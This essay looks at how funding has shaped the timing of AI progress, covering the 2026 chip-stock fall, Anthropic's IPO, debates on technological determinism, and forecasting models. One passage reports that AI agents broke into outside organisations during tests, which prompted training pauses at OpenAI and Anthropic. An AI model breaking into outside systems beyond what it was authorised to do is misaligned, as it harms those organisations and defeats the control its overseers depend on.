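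A much larger fall came on 5 November, two days after the Democrats won the midterm elections. Financial Express' *$1 trillion tech wipeout* reports that the Nasdaq fell 5.5% that day, and that among chipmakers, Nvidia fell 9.3% and Micron and AMD fell about 17% each. Nvidia alone lost more than $440 billion of market value.

The Korea Times' *Gathering AI storm clouds doom tech stocks to darkest day* (2026) lists several causes for the fall in tech stocks. Investors feared that newly elected Democrats would slow the construction of data centres, which many communities oppose. UBS analysts estimated that construction pauses could put around 30% of the American capacity expected in 2028 at risk. Interest rates had risen in late summer, which hurt the "neoclouds", smaller companies such as CoreWeave that borrow heavily to build data centres and rent them out. The price of insuring CoreWeave's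 debt against default rose to a record.

Shares in the companies that buy the chips fell much less than shares in the companies that sell them. Amazon and Alphabet each lost 2.2% that day, and Microsoft lost 3.6%. A delayed data centre costs Nvidia a sale but leaves Amazon with more cash, so this pattern suggests that investors expected a slowdown in construction more than they expected customers to abandon AI.

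### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic sold shares to the public two weeks later, in the middle of the fall. According to The Paypers, prospective buyers considered a valuation of up to $2 trillion fair in early October. They lowered it to $1.4–1.5 trillion after seeing the company's finances, and to $1.2–1.3 trillion after 5 November.

Demand was still strong. Anthropic priced the shares at $83, above its planned range of $70 to $78, and sold more than it had intended. They opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The Nasdaq had lost more than 11% since early October, and Stan (2026) notes in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that US indexes were at seven-month lows.

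Anthropic's public offering brought in $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in a stock market debut. About $79 billion went to Anthropic and the rest to existing shareholders. A private sale of shares to other companies brought in another $26 billion. Ya Libnan's *Anthropic set for Nasdaq trading debut after completing largest IPO in history* (2026) names AMD, Broadcom, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia among the buyers, and all five supply Anthropic with chips or computing power. The public offering was about three times as large as the private sale, so outside investors were willing to pay for AI without the suppliers' encouragement.

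One good day of trading is weak evidence of how shares will do over the following year. The financial firm Truist studied 32 of the largest listings and found that more than half of the shares fell by at least 50% at some point in their first year. But Anthropic keeps the money it raised whatever the shares do next.

OpenAI had decided not to list in 2026. The Paypers reports that it was seeking private money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. In late September, Bloomberg had reported a target of about $1.4 trillion. If both reports are right, the price of OpenAI's shares had fallen, but the company could still raise money.

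### A funding downturn or a fall in share prices?

By mid-November, the four largest sponsors had announced only one spending cut, and it was small. Microsoft lowered its planned capex for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion, which it attributed to other companies delivering capacity late. Meta raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Fitzgerald's total for the four went from $720–745 billion in July to $720–740 billion in October, still about three quarters more than in 2025.

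Investors expected more cuts. In Bank of America's November survey of fund managers, which PYMNTS cites, 52% expected at least one of the big data-centre companies to announce a reduction within six months, and only 16% wanted companies to raise their capital spending. None of the 180 technology executives PYMNTS surveyed at large American companies planned to reduce their AI budget, but that survey took place between May and July, before the market fell.

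In the autumn of 2026, share prices fell and funding began to tighten for the neoclouds. This was not an AI winter, because the largest sponsors were still spending far more than in 2025. The neoclouds resemble the Lisp machine makers of the 1980s, specialised companies that went under while larger computer companies survived. But the Lisp machine makers were hurt by a cheaper rival product, while the neoclouds' problem so far is the cost of borrowing.

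The sponsors of 2026 depend less on outside money than those of the 1980s did. DARPA relied on Congress, whereas Microsoft can pay for its data centres from its own income, without borrowing. Some companies also have owners who are hard to overrule. Anthropic gives its seven founders 50.1% of the votes on most matters through a single special share (*Form S-1 Registration Statement*, 2026), and Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta. Other shareholders who dislike the spending can sell, but they can't order a cut as DARPA's managers could.

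AI products also have more customers than expert systems ever did. More than 11,900 of Anthropic's customers each paid it at least $100,000 over the year to September, up from about 950 a year earlier. But the expert-system companies lost many of their buyers once the cost of maintenance became clear, and Anthropic's buyers could leave faster because many have no long contract.

The number of sponsors makes funding look safer than it is, as it did in the 1980s. In 2026 a few companies fear each other, buy from the same chipmakers, own shares in the same laboratories and borrow in the same markets. If OpenAI or Anthropic couldn't pay its bills, Microsoft, Google or Amazon would lose a customer and part of an investment at the same time, and would then be least willing to rescue it.

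The steady capital spending plans are also weaker evidence than they appear. Spending can stay high for a while after a sponsor has lost interest, as it did with Strategic Computing in 1988. In late 2026, companies were paying for chips and buildings they had ordered long before October. If they changed their minds in November, it would show up first in their 2027 budgets, which they usually announce with their results in late January and early February.

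## Did technology alone decide when AI took off?

If companies cut their AI budgets in 2027, the effect on AI will depend on how much sponsors can change the technology's timing. The history up to 2012 suggests that they can change it within limits, though a strict technological determinist would say they can't change it at all. In the early 1990s, training a network like the one that won the 2012 image contest would have cost far more than any sponsor was likely to pay. By 2012 a student could afford it. Different funding decisions might have brought the takeoff forward by up to about ten years, but probably couldn't have delayed it long past 2012.

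### What determinists claim

People use "technological determinism" for two ideas: that technology shapes society, and that technology itself develops in a way nobody controls. A book review by Martin quotes a definition that joins them, in which innovation drives social progress and "in turn follows an 'inevitable' course". Only the inevitable course matters for the timing of AI. Determinists make at least three different claims about it:

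- Technology follows its own path on its own timetable, whatever people choose or pay for.
- Technologies have to come in a certain order, but nothing fixes the dates.
- People can decline a technology, but rivals who adopt it will eventually force them to follow or will overtake them.

In *Do Machines Make History?*, the economist Robert Heilbroner (1967) argued that technologies have to arrive in a fixed order, with the steam mill after the hand mill and nuclear power after electricity. He pointed out that inventors often find the same thing at about the same time, that technology rarely makes big leaps, and that scientists can say roughly what it will be able to do in 25 or 50 years. He explained the order by what people know and what industry can make. James Watt's steam engine, for example, needed accurately cast iron cylinders as well as an understanding of steam. Heilbroner thought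 Charles Babbage's mechanical calculator failed because it was "a machine born too soon".

But Heilbroner, one of the best-known defenders of determinism, denied that anyone could lay down "future timetables of technical discovery". He also thought the pace of technical change depended partly on money, because the slow accumulation of capital limited what industries could make. His essay became a classic of the debate, and *Does Technology Drive History?* (Smith, 1994) reprinted it.

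Sociologists began to attack technological determinism in the 1980s by studying how people settled on particular designs. Trevor Pinch and Wiebe Bijker took the bicycle as their example. Young men liked the dangerous high-wheeled model because it was fast and impressive, while other people wanted something safer, and it took years for one design to satisfy both groups. This approach now dominates the academic study of technology. Technology and Society's *Is the AI "Revolution" the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* criticises the politician Bernie Sanders for describing AI as an independent force, on the grounds that most scholars reject that view.

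The political scientist Allan Dafoe has tried to reconcile the two sides, in a 2015 paper on determinism and in an interview with 80,000 Hours. He observes that scholars who study technology close up usually find people making choices, while those who study it over centuries usually find trends that nobody seems to control. Both can be right at their own scale. AI's history looks similar. Up close it is full of individual decisions, such as Licklider's grants to MIT, but the price of computing fell steadily throughout.

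Dafoe attributes the long trends to military and economic competition. People can at first choose whether to adopt a new technology, but once one group gains an advantage from it, the others have to adopt it or lose ground. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, similarly argue that states adopt technology faster when they fear attack or coercion. They also note that most states rely on technology invented abroad. Their argument therefore explains how a technology spreads better than it explains when somebody first makes it work.

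Dafoe now works on safety and governance at Google DeepMind, and AI companies stand to benefit from the idea that competition leaves them little choice. But he developed his theory as an academic in the early 2010s, long before he joined the company.

### Does the need for money refute determinism?

The history of AI funding suggests a simple argument against the strongest kind of determinism:

1. Progress in AI needed computing power, data and trained people.
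2. All of these cost money.
3. Whether sponsors paid depended on politics and persuasion.
4. The date of the takeoff therefore depended on people's choices.

AI clearly needed computing power, data and people. Speech recognition had a good statistical method by 1975, but it didn't work on home computers until the 1990s, after computers, recordings and methods had all improved.

All of this cost money, but AI's sponsors didn't pay for most of it. A sponsor who loses faith in AI can't delay a graphics chip that gamers are paying for. Trained researchers are the main exception, because training them takes years and few others will pay for it. The hands-on experience that Hinton's students had built up by 2009, for example, depended on research grants.

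Politics and persuasion affected ARPA's budgets, and fear of Japan led several governments to spend more in the 1980s. But more expensive projects need more persuasion. A billion-dollar project usually needs a government or a very large company, while a research agency can fund a ten-million-dollar one. Researchers could buy two $500 graphics cards without approval from Congress. As computing became cheaper, fewer people had the power to stop a given experiment.

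The conclusion is therefore true but weak, because it would hold whether other choices had moved the takeoff by a week or by fifty years. A determinist could accept the whole argument and reply that, with many possible sponsors, one was bound to fund the research before long.

### Several inventors and several sponsors

The determinist's best evidence is that several people often invent the same thing independently. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 such cases, and in 1961 Robert Merton argued that this is the normal pattern in science. If an idea has several inventors, losing one of them shouldn't matter much.

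At least four people worked out versions of backpropagation, the method for training networks with several layers. Seppo Linnainmaa, a Finnish student, published the core calculation in 1970 as a way to track rounding errors. Paul Werbos described it in his 1974 doctoral thesis at Harvard and later applied it to neural networks. David Parker and Yann LeCun each worked out versions in the mid-1980s. According to Understanding AI's *Why the deep learning boom caught almost everyone by surprise*, the 1986 paper by Hinton and his colleagues made the idea popular.

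This is good evidence that somebody was going to find backpropagation, but much weaker evidence about when it would be widely used, because 16 years passed between Linnainmaa's work and the paper that made the method popular. Few people were looking for a way to train neural networks in the 1970s, partly because the field had lost its funding and reputation.

Lists of multiple inventions are also biased, because they include only ideas that somebody found and can't show how many good ideas people missed. The count also depends on how similar two inventions must be to count as the same one. Heilbroner himself admitted that "simultaneity" is an impressionistic concept.

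Having many sponsors should protect a technology in the same way as having many inventors. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that each sponsor's researchers have a 10% chance of making a certain breakthrough in any year, independently of the others. With n sponsors, the average wait in years is

1 / (1 − 0.9ⁿ)

| Sponsors | Average wait | Average wait if one withdraws | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
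| 1 | 10 years | Never happens | No limit |
| 2 | 5.3 years | 10 years | 4.7 years |
| 5 | 2.4 years | 2.9 years | 6 months |
| 10 | 1.5 years | 1.6 years | 5 weeks |

One sponsor's decision matters a great deal when a field has one or two sponsors, and very little when it has ten. American AI in the 1960s was near the top of this table, since ARPA supplied about three quarters of its money. Neural networks lost most of their American support in that decade, but researchers in Europe and Japan continued working on them, which fits the middle rows. The calculation is too optimistic when sponsors share a reason for spending, as they did in the 1980s.

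By 2012, several groups were also close to the result that started the takeoff. Dan Cireşan and colleagues, who worked with Schmidhuber in Switzerland, had been training networks on graphics chips since at least 2010. If Hinton's students had never entered the image contest, another group would probably have produced a similar result within a few years.

### Could deep learning have arrived in the 1990s?

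If the takeoff could hardly have come much later, how much earlier could it have come? Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, ran an experiment that helps answer this. He described it in *Deep Neural Nets: 33 years ago and 33 years from now* (2022; copy on Gwern's website).

Karpathy rebuilt a network that LeCun and colleagues had made in 1989 to read handwritten ZIP codes. The original took three days to train on a Sun workstation, making 23 passes through 7,291 small images of digits. Karpathy's laptop did the same work in about 90 seconds. The original images seem to be lost, so he shrank digits from a later collection to the same size. His copy misread 82 of 2,007 test images, compared with 102 for the original, which is close enough for a fair comparison.

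He then improved the network with methods that researchers developed or adopted later, without making it bigger:

| Version | Mistakes on the test | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Original network, 1989 | 102 | 5.00% |
| Karpathy's copy | 82 | 4.09% |
| A different measure of error during training | 87 | 4.38% |
| Also a newer rule for adjusting the weights | 72 | 3.59% |
| Also training pictures shifted by up to one pixel | 43 | 2.19% |
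| Also dropout and a simpler response function for each unit | 32 | 1.59% |
| The copy with 50,000 training pictures and no new methods | 54 | 2.74% |
| The new methods and 50,000 pictures together | 24 | 1.25% |

Dropout switches off some units at random during training, so that the network can't rely too heavily on any of them. Both dropout and the shifted pictures stop a network from memorising its examples, and the two biggest improvements came with them. When he changed only the measure of training error, the number of mistakes rose slightly.

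Better methods removed about 60% of the mistakes, and seven times as much data removed about a third. Researchers in 1989 could have used all of these methods if they had known them. Karpathy estimates that training with them would have taken almost 12 days instead of three.

The extra data would have been harder to use. Labelling the pictures would have added cost, and training would have taken about 90 days on the old workstation. He went through the larger set 100 times, so the network processed about 30 times as many examples as in 1989.

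After these changes, Karpathy ran out of easy improvements. He thought further progress would require a larger network and eventually a bigger computer. Many of the important methods invented since 1989 help only in much larger networks. For example, he tried a tiny version of the Transformer, the design used in language models, and it did worse than the old network.

The experiment probably overstates what better methods alone could have achieved. Karpathy knew which ideas had worked over the previous 33 years. He also seems to have judged every change on the same 2,007 test pictures, which makes the final figures look slightly better than they should. And he could test ideas much faster. A hundred trials of the original network would take two and a half hours on his laptop but would have taken 300 days on one workstation in 1989, so slow computers delayed the discovery of methods as well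 as their use.

Reading digits is also much easier than recognising photographs. One can estimate the gap by multiplying, for each network, the calculations per picture, the number of training pictures and the number of passes through them. LeCun's network needed about 64,000 multiplications per picture. The 2012 contest winner needed roughly 700 million, and its makers trained it with about 90 passes through 1.2 million pictures.

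The table also includes a network with about 12 million weights that Cireşan and colleagues published in 2010. cybertronai's *mnist-deep-mlp* summarises their results. The network had a plain design that researchers of the late 1980s would have recognised, and it misread only 0.35% of a standard set of digits. Most of the improvement came from distorting the training pictures in a new way on every pass, since the same network trained without distortions misread about 1.6% of the digits.

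For the last column, computers are assumed to double in speed every 18 months, which makes them about 100 times as fast after ten years.

| Network | Calculation needed, compared with 1989 | Time on one 1989 workstation | Time on one 1999 workstation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun's digit reader, 1989 | 1 | 3 days | 43 minutes |
| Cireşan's digit reader, 2010 | 54,000 times | 440 years | 4.4 years |
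| Photograph network, 2012 | 7 million times | 58,000 years | 580 years |

By 1999 a laboratory with ten workstations could have matched the digit reader of 2010 in about half a year. Whether the photograph network could have been trained earlier depended much more on money. To train it in six months with workstations at $10,000 each, a sponsor would have needed about 116,000 of them in 1989, costing about $1.2 billion, or about 1,160 in 1999, costing about $12 million. In 2012 the two graphics cards that trained it cost about $1,000 and took less than a week.

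These rough estimates could be several times too high or too low. Better programming would have reduced the computing needed, but a thousand workstations can't share one job perfectly. Moravec told Hanson in 1998 that he and many others had run learning programs on a few dozen machines for weeks over the holidays, but that users complained about the slowdown when anyone tried this routinely. Three dozen workstations would have needed about 16 years for the photograph network.

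Moravec said it always took about five years to get a specialized machine and its software working well enough for vision research, and by then ordinary computers could do the same work more cheaply. If ordinary computers double in speed every 18 months, they become about ten times as fast in five years. A specialized machine therefore had to start with more than a tenfold speed advantage to be worth building.

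Still, a research funder could have afforded $12 million. DARPA had approved about $14 million a year for neural networks at the end of the 1980s, when the same experiment would have cost a hundred times as much. By 1999 the experiment was affordable, but neural networks were out of favour and nobody had a million labelled photographs. A sponsor would have had to pay for the computers and the pictures without good evidence that a bigger network would do better.

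A determined sponsor might therefore have produced something like the 2012 result around 2000, if it had gambled on the right method. The years-gained formula gives a similar answer, since a budget 12,000 times as large equals about 14 years of progress if price-performance doubles every year. Gaining five years seems more realistic than gaining ten or so, which is an upper limit because it assumes that researchers would have found the necessary methods without another decade of trial and error.

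Dafoe similarly argues in his 80,000 Hours interview that neural network breakthroughs couldn't have come before computing was cheap enough, and were unlikely to come much later, because by then any doctoral student could experiment. The second claim fits 2012 very well, but the first is less firm than he suggests, since a rich sponsor can pay for an experiment years before a student can afford it. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that costly early investment might likewise have brought electric cars forward by five or ten years.

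### Did it have to be neural networks?

Sponsors may have had more influence over the kind of AI people built than over when it took off. Electric power is a useful comparison. According to *Technological inevitability* (2008), the historian Thomas Hughes shows in *Networks of Power* that engineers could turn the same scientific discoveries into several different systems. Britain had many small local power stations, which Hughes thought suited its political traditions better than one national system. Dafoe uses the same case to argue for the influence of competition, because Britain adopted a national grid once the local stations became too expensive.

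AI followed a similar course. For about 25 years the largest sponsor funded mainly symbolic programs, and most AI researchers worked on them. After 2012 the leading companies switched to neural networks within a few years, because they saw that these did better on shared tests and feared falling behind. Sponsors could support a less effective approach for decades only while there was no market and nobody had much to gain from a better one.

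It is harder to say whether another approach could have won than whether AI would have arrived. The hardware lottery argument is that different chips might have favoured a different kind of AI. Dafoe thinks that people often exaggerate such effects, and that some technologies were simply much more practical than the alternatives. Cyc is slight evidence for his view, since it never gained general common sense despite decades of work and a large staff. But Cyc is only one project, and nobody has used as much computing power on any alternative as companies now use on neural networks.

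### Choosing to wait

The sponsors discussed so far turned AI down because they doubted it would work or had better uses for their money. People can also hold back a technology because they think it is dangerous. Katja Grace of AI Impacts made the case for slowing AI in her 2022 essay *Let's think about slowing down AI*. She argued that people often decline technologies that look valuable, so useful technologies don't always get built. She also argued that racing to build advanced AI is not always in the racers' interest, because a country gains nothing by building it first if the AI is likely to kill everyone.

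AI Impacts has since collected cases in which people resisted a technology despite strong incentives. Examples include experiments in geoengineering (altering the climate on purpose) and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. These cases show that people sometimes hold back, but they are weaker evidence of how long restraint would last for AI, because a country that runs no geoengineering experiments doesn't fall behind its rivals in trade or war.

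Dafoe's main historical case, which involves war, is Japan. By his account, Japan's rulers gave up firearms in the 17th century and paid gunsmiths to stop making them until the skill disappeared. In 1853 an American fleet of steamships arrived and forced the country to open to trade, and Japan modernised within a few decades. Dafoe concludes that the Japanese could refuse modern weapons only until a stronger power chose to intervene.

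Japan's rulers refused guns for about 200 years. Their country was an island at peace, with no serious enemy nearby, so they had little reason to improve their weapons. AI companies have a strong reason to improve their technology, because their rivals are often only months behind.

A simple rule shows why this matters. Suppose the leading company stops for P months, and its closest rival is L months behind and keeps working at the same speed. The most advanced AI in the world is then delayed by

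the smaller of P and L

If the leading company is three months ahead and pauses for six months, the frontier is delayed by only three months, and the company ends up three months behind its rival. If every company pauses, the delay is the full six months. This calculation may understate the effect of one company's pause, because rivals that copy the leader will have less to copy.

Anthropic's policy moved closer to this logic in February 2026. Semafor reported that the company had dropped its promise to stop development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

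AI companies did pause some training later that year, after AI agents had broken into outside organisations during tests. OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks in August and held back its largest planned run until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra*. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company suspended some of its riskier training for several weeks. In late September, the Associated Press reported that OpenAI had paused training of its latest models again and would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

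These pauses show that companies can choose to stop, even with billions of dollars at stake. They are only weak evidence that such choices affect when advanced AI arrives, because the pauses in August were short and other companies carried on. Google announced a new frontier model on 30 September, days after OpenAI's second pause became public.

A longer delay would need an agreement among rivals. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) present an interview about how the United States and China might agree to slow AI down. Even under this plan, only 8% of Americans would be in paid work by the mid-2030s, so it would delay the most powerful systems without preventing them.

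Cheaper computing makes any such agreement harder to keep. In 1989 only governments and the largest companies could have paid for the photograph network, so an agreement among them would have been enough to stop it. By 1999 thousands of organisations could have afforded it, and by 2012 almost anyone with a job could have. Only a few companies can afford to build the most advanced systems of 2026, but that number will grow if the cost of matching those systems falls as the photograph network's cost did.

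## What dependence on funding means for forecasts of AI progress

Anyone who forecasts when AI will reach some level has to make an assumption about how much people will spend on it, but many early forecasters never stated theirs. This assumption matters a lot in 2026 because the cost of the largest training runs has been growing about 3.5-fold a year. If that growth stopped, a hundredfold increase in useful computing power could take about six months or almost nine years longer, depending on how much progress comes from better methods.

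### Old forecasts and the money they assumed

In 1960, Herbert Simon predicted that machines would soon be able to do any job in an organisation. *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*, Luke Muehlhauser's 2016 review for the Open Philanthropy Project, quotes the longer passage, which is more careful than the prediction sounds on its own. Simon distinguished the jobs machines would be able to do from those it would be economical to give them, and he expected people to keep jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment. In that passage, he considered the cost of using intelligent machines but did not estimate the cost of developing them.

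In 1962 the mathematician I. J. Good guessed that machines able to design better machines would arrive in 1978, at a cost of 10^(8.7 ± 1.0) dollars, or about $500 million with a range from $50 million to $5 billion. That budget would probably have been too small, though one could argue that his forecast never got a fair test, since nobody made a single investment of that size in AI. In 1978, $500 million would have bought about 62 Cray-1 supercomputers, with a combined speed of roughly 5,400 MIPS. Moravec later estimated that matching the human brain takes 100 million MIPS, and the Crays would have fallen short even if his estimate was too high by a factor of a thousand.

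McCarthy thought AI needed brilliant scientists before it needed money. According to Muehlhauser, he said in 1977 that it needed "1.7 Einsteins" and three tenths of a Manhattan Project, in that order. He expected AI to take between five and 500 years.

Moravec predicted in 1998 that cheap machines would be powerful enough for human-level AI in the 2020s. By his figures, the largest supercomputers would reach that power around 2008. He didn't count them because he thought nobody would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person when millions of real people were available. He based his forecast instead on when the price would fall to about $1,000. That 20,000-fold drop takes 14 years if prices halve every year and 21 years if they halve every 18 months. The gap between 2008 and the 2020s therefore came almost entirely from his assumption about what sponsors would pay.

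The assumption failed, since training GPT-4 in 2023 cost well over $20 million. Moravec had described the reason in the same paper, which noted that a company can train a program once on a very large computer and then copy it to many machines. If a million people use the result, a $20 million training run costs only $20 per customer. Sponsors exceeded his limit in the same decade he had named for the cheap machines, so his date looks more accurate than the reasoning behind it.

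AI forecasts in general have a poor record. Armstrong and Sotala collected 95 predictions of when AI would arrive and found that experts' dates were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed. The most common prediction was that AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years. Muehlhauser cautions that such collections are not very diverse. In the set of 65 he examined, about 70% came from the earliest AI scientists, a close circle of futurists from the 1990s, or one series of interviews. Researchers as a group were less optimistic than the famous quotations suggest. In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists, 42% thought human-level AI was more than 50 years away.

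The number of forecasts did not rise with funding, either. The set contains only three predictions of human-level AI from 1971 to 1992, although sponsors spent heavily on expert systems in the 1980s. Few people expected those systems to become generally intelligent. Two of the three predictions came from Moravec and one from the AI scientist David Waltz. Both men extrapolated the growth of computing power, so their forecasts depended on falling computing prices rather than larger research budgets.

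ing for prices to fall rather than for budgets to rise.

Forecasters have done a little better at ranking areas of AI. AI Impacts' *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* concludes that the surveyed experts had some idea of which areas would advance fastest. Text generation and coding advanced faster than the experts forecast, while game playing and robotics advanced more slowly. Companies later spent heavily on language models, which may explain part of the difference.

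### Splitting progress into money, prices and methods

In a separate study of AI timelines, Muehlhauser suggests that it is easier to forecast how much computing a given sum will buy than to forecast which technology will provide it. One can use this by splitting progress into three parts:

growth in effective compute = growth in spending × growth in price-performance × algorithmic progress

Effective compute is the amount of computing a developer would have needed with older methods to get the same result. If better methods halve the computing a task needs, the same computer provides twice the effective compute.

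Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, has figures for the first two parts. The compute used to train leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. Chip performance per dollar has grown 1.49-fold a year since 2023, though it barely improved until mid-2024 and then doubled as a new generation of chips took over. Dividing 5 by 1.49 gives spending growth of about 3.4-fold a year, close to Epoch AI's direct estimate of 3.5.

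The time needed for a hundredfold increase is

years = log(100) ÷ log(yearly growth)

Without algorithmic progress, this gives 2.9 years at the current rate and 11.5 years if spending stays flat. The next table adds algorithmic progress.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Years to a hundredfold increase, spending growing | Years, spending flat | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.9 | 11.5 | 8.7 |
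| 1.6-fold | 2.2 | 5.3 | 3.1 |
| 3-fold | 1.7 | 3.1 | 1.4 |
| 10-fold | 1.2 | 1.7 | 0.5 |

Estimates of algorithmic progress vary so much that any of the last three rows could be right. The lowest comes from Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, which holds the training data and model size fixed and so leaves out gains from better data. Ho and colleagues made the best-known estimate, threefold, in 2024, using models released between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists two similar figures, a guess of about fourfold by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and a threefold estimate from *The Price of Progress* (2025) based on the cost of running models.

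Ho now thinks the figure is higher. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, from February 2026, he gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. He adds that his answer might vary from day to day.

Higher estimates measure how quickly developers can catch up to abilities that already exist. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the compute needed to reach an existing level of ability falls 16-fold to 60-fold a year. Developers who are catching up can train on the outputs of a stronger model. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of a larger model's abilities with about 3% of the training compute. A company at the frontier has no stronger model to learn from, so a forecast of frontier progress based on the catch-up rate would be too optimistic.

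Growth in training compute could also slow while spending keeps rising. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* attributes about a third of the growth since 2020 to longer training runs, and runs much longer than a year seem unlikely. The largest runs are also using a growing share of the world's chips, because their compute grows fivefold a year while the total computing power of AI chips sold grows only 2.5-fold. If both trends continue, the largest run's share will roughly double every year, which can't go on for long.

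### How forecasting models treat investment

The forecasting models differ mainly in who decides how much to spend. In her 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra used comparisons with the brain to estimate how much compute it would take to train an AI that could transform the economy, and then asked when somebody could afford it. She assumed that the cost of the largest training run would reach about $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of US economic output. Doubling every two years is 1.4-fold growth a year, far below the recent rate of 3.5-fold a year. Her median date was around 2050. Ho notes that this may have been more than a decade too late because Cotra underestimated algorithmic progress, and that Cotra's more recent estimate is probably in the 2030s.

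In Tom Davidson's 2023 model, companies invest more in training, chips and research as AI takes over more tasks in the economy, and this investment makes AI more capable. His median estimate for the time between AI that can do 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that can do all of them was about three years. The model fits the cycle of capability and revenue at Anthropic, but it doesn't include anything like a market panic.

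Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) models the whole economy. A single benevolent planner chooses how much to invest in chips, data centres and research to maximise the value of everyone's future consumption. Expanding capacity quickly costs extra. The planner captures the whole benefit of a success, so s in the sponsor's rule is 100%. Users can lower s with an add-on that makes the planner ignore part of the benefit of research. In another add-on, the planner is unsure how much compute is needed for automation and learns from the results, which should make its spending more cautious.

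The planner is useful for estimating how much investment would be worthwhile, but a poor guide to how much companies will invest. Companies may cut spending because shares have fallen or voters oppose data centres, while a planner who knows the returns would not.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (Whitfill, Snodin and Becker, 2025) is the most direct study of a slowdown. It forecasts the time horizon, a measure developed by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. An AI's time horizon is the time a skilled person needs to do software tasks that the AI completes half the time. It doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025.

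Their argument has three steps. First, the time horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the quality of the algorithms. Second, researchers improve algorithms by running experiments, so algorithmic progress also depends on compute. Third, the time horizon and compute both grew at steady rates from 2019 to 2025. They conclude that

future horizon growth = (past horizon growth ÷ past compute growth) × future compute growth

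Growth here means the exponential rate. If compute growth fell by half, a doubling time of seven months would become 14 months.

They applied this to OpenAI's 2025 projections of its spending, in which growth slows from about 2028. An AI with a 50% chance of completing a one-month task would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% reliability, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress they require comes after the slowdown begins.

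Whitfill and colleagues checked their prediction by comparing models of different sizes within two families, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. The time horizon rose with compute roughly as predicted, but it levelled off somewhat in the largest models. If that levelling off is real, a one-week horizon would come seven years late instead of two. When they added human researchers to their model, halving compute growth cut horizon growth by about 45% instead of 50%.

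The weakest point is the assumption that capability and compute keep growing in proportion. Since the first reasoning models in September 2024, Epoch AI's index of capabilities has risen by 14 points a year, compared with 6 points for models that don't reason. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* put the time horizon's doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The growth rate of training compute didn't double over this period, so something else must have contributed, such as better data or more compute used while the model answers. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), METR's original paper, has a milder forecast, in which limits on compute slow growth in the time horizon "somewhat" and developers partly compensate by investing more in algorithms.

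The slowdown had not begun by late 2026. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports that spending on compute was tripling each year at OpenAI and quadrupling at Anthropic. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, which supports Burry's figure over the $5 billion that Israel National News gave.

Other forecasters disagree about what comes next. The philosopher Toby Ord expects "appreciable slowing in 2027+", according to a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* used a doubling time of 4 to 4.5 months for the time horizon. The project assumes that developers move as fast as technically feasible, so its forecasts are best read as conditional on funding not running short.

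### Algorithmic progress may need compute

The table of delays assumes that algorithmic progress continues at the same rate when spending stops growing. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, give reasons to doubt this. Ho had earlier found that better algorithms made language-model training 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach and colleagues tried to reproduce that gain by removing improvements from a small modern model one at a time.

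Most of the improvements made little difference. All the tested improvements together gave less than a tenfold gain. Their effects often overlapped, so multiplying the individual gains overstated the total.

The exception was the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to Transformers. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the Transformer to reach a fairly easy level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a harder one, so the Transformer's advantage grows with the size of the training run. The advantage is about 350-fold when extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute. Correcting the balance between a model's size and the amount of its training text, another improvement that depends on scale, added a factor of 3.7.

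In total, Gundlach and colleagues could account for a 3,360-fold gain, or about 2.1-fold a year. In logarithmic terms, 88% of it came from the two improvements that depend on scale. A developer who had used these methods without buying more compute would have gained far less.

A rough calculation shows how much a spending freeze could slow progress. Suppose, as an extreme case, that 88% of algorithmic progress rises and falls with compute growth. When spending is flat, compute grows 1.49-fold a year instead of the 4.1-fold in the historical data, and algorithmic progress drops from 2.1-fold a year to about 1.3-fold. A hundredfold increase in effective compute then takes almost seven years, compared with four if algorithmic progress had stayed at 2.1-fold.

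The true effect is probably smaller, because part of the Transformer's gain came all at once when people adopted it. The largest model in the experiments also had only 29 million parameters, and the results for 2023 require extrapolating over several orders of magnitude. The experiments leave out everything developed after 2023, including reasoning models.

Ho thinks that better data explains much of the rest, partly because AI improved in 2025 without much growth in training compute. But OpenAI and Anthropic spend billions of dollars on data, and one supplier, Surge AI, had more than $1 billion in revenue. If data is the main source of algorithmic progress, a funding cut would still slow that progress by reducing spending on data.

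Less compute may also make new methods harder to find. An OpenAI researcher quoted by Ho says that many ideas look good at small scale but not at large scale, and the reverse can also happen. Researchers with 1-MIPS computers faced a similar problem because hand-written vision programs beat learning programs on their machines.

### AI systems that do AI research

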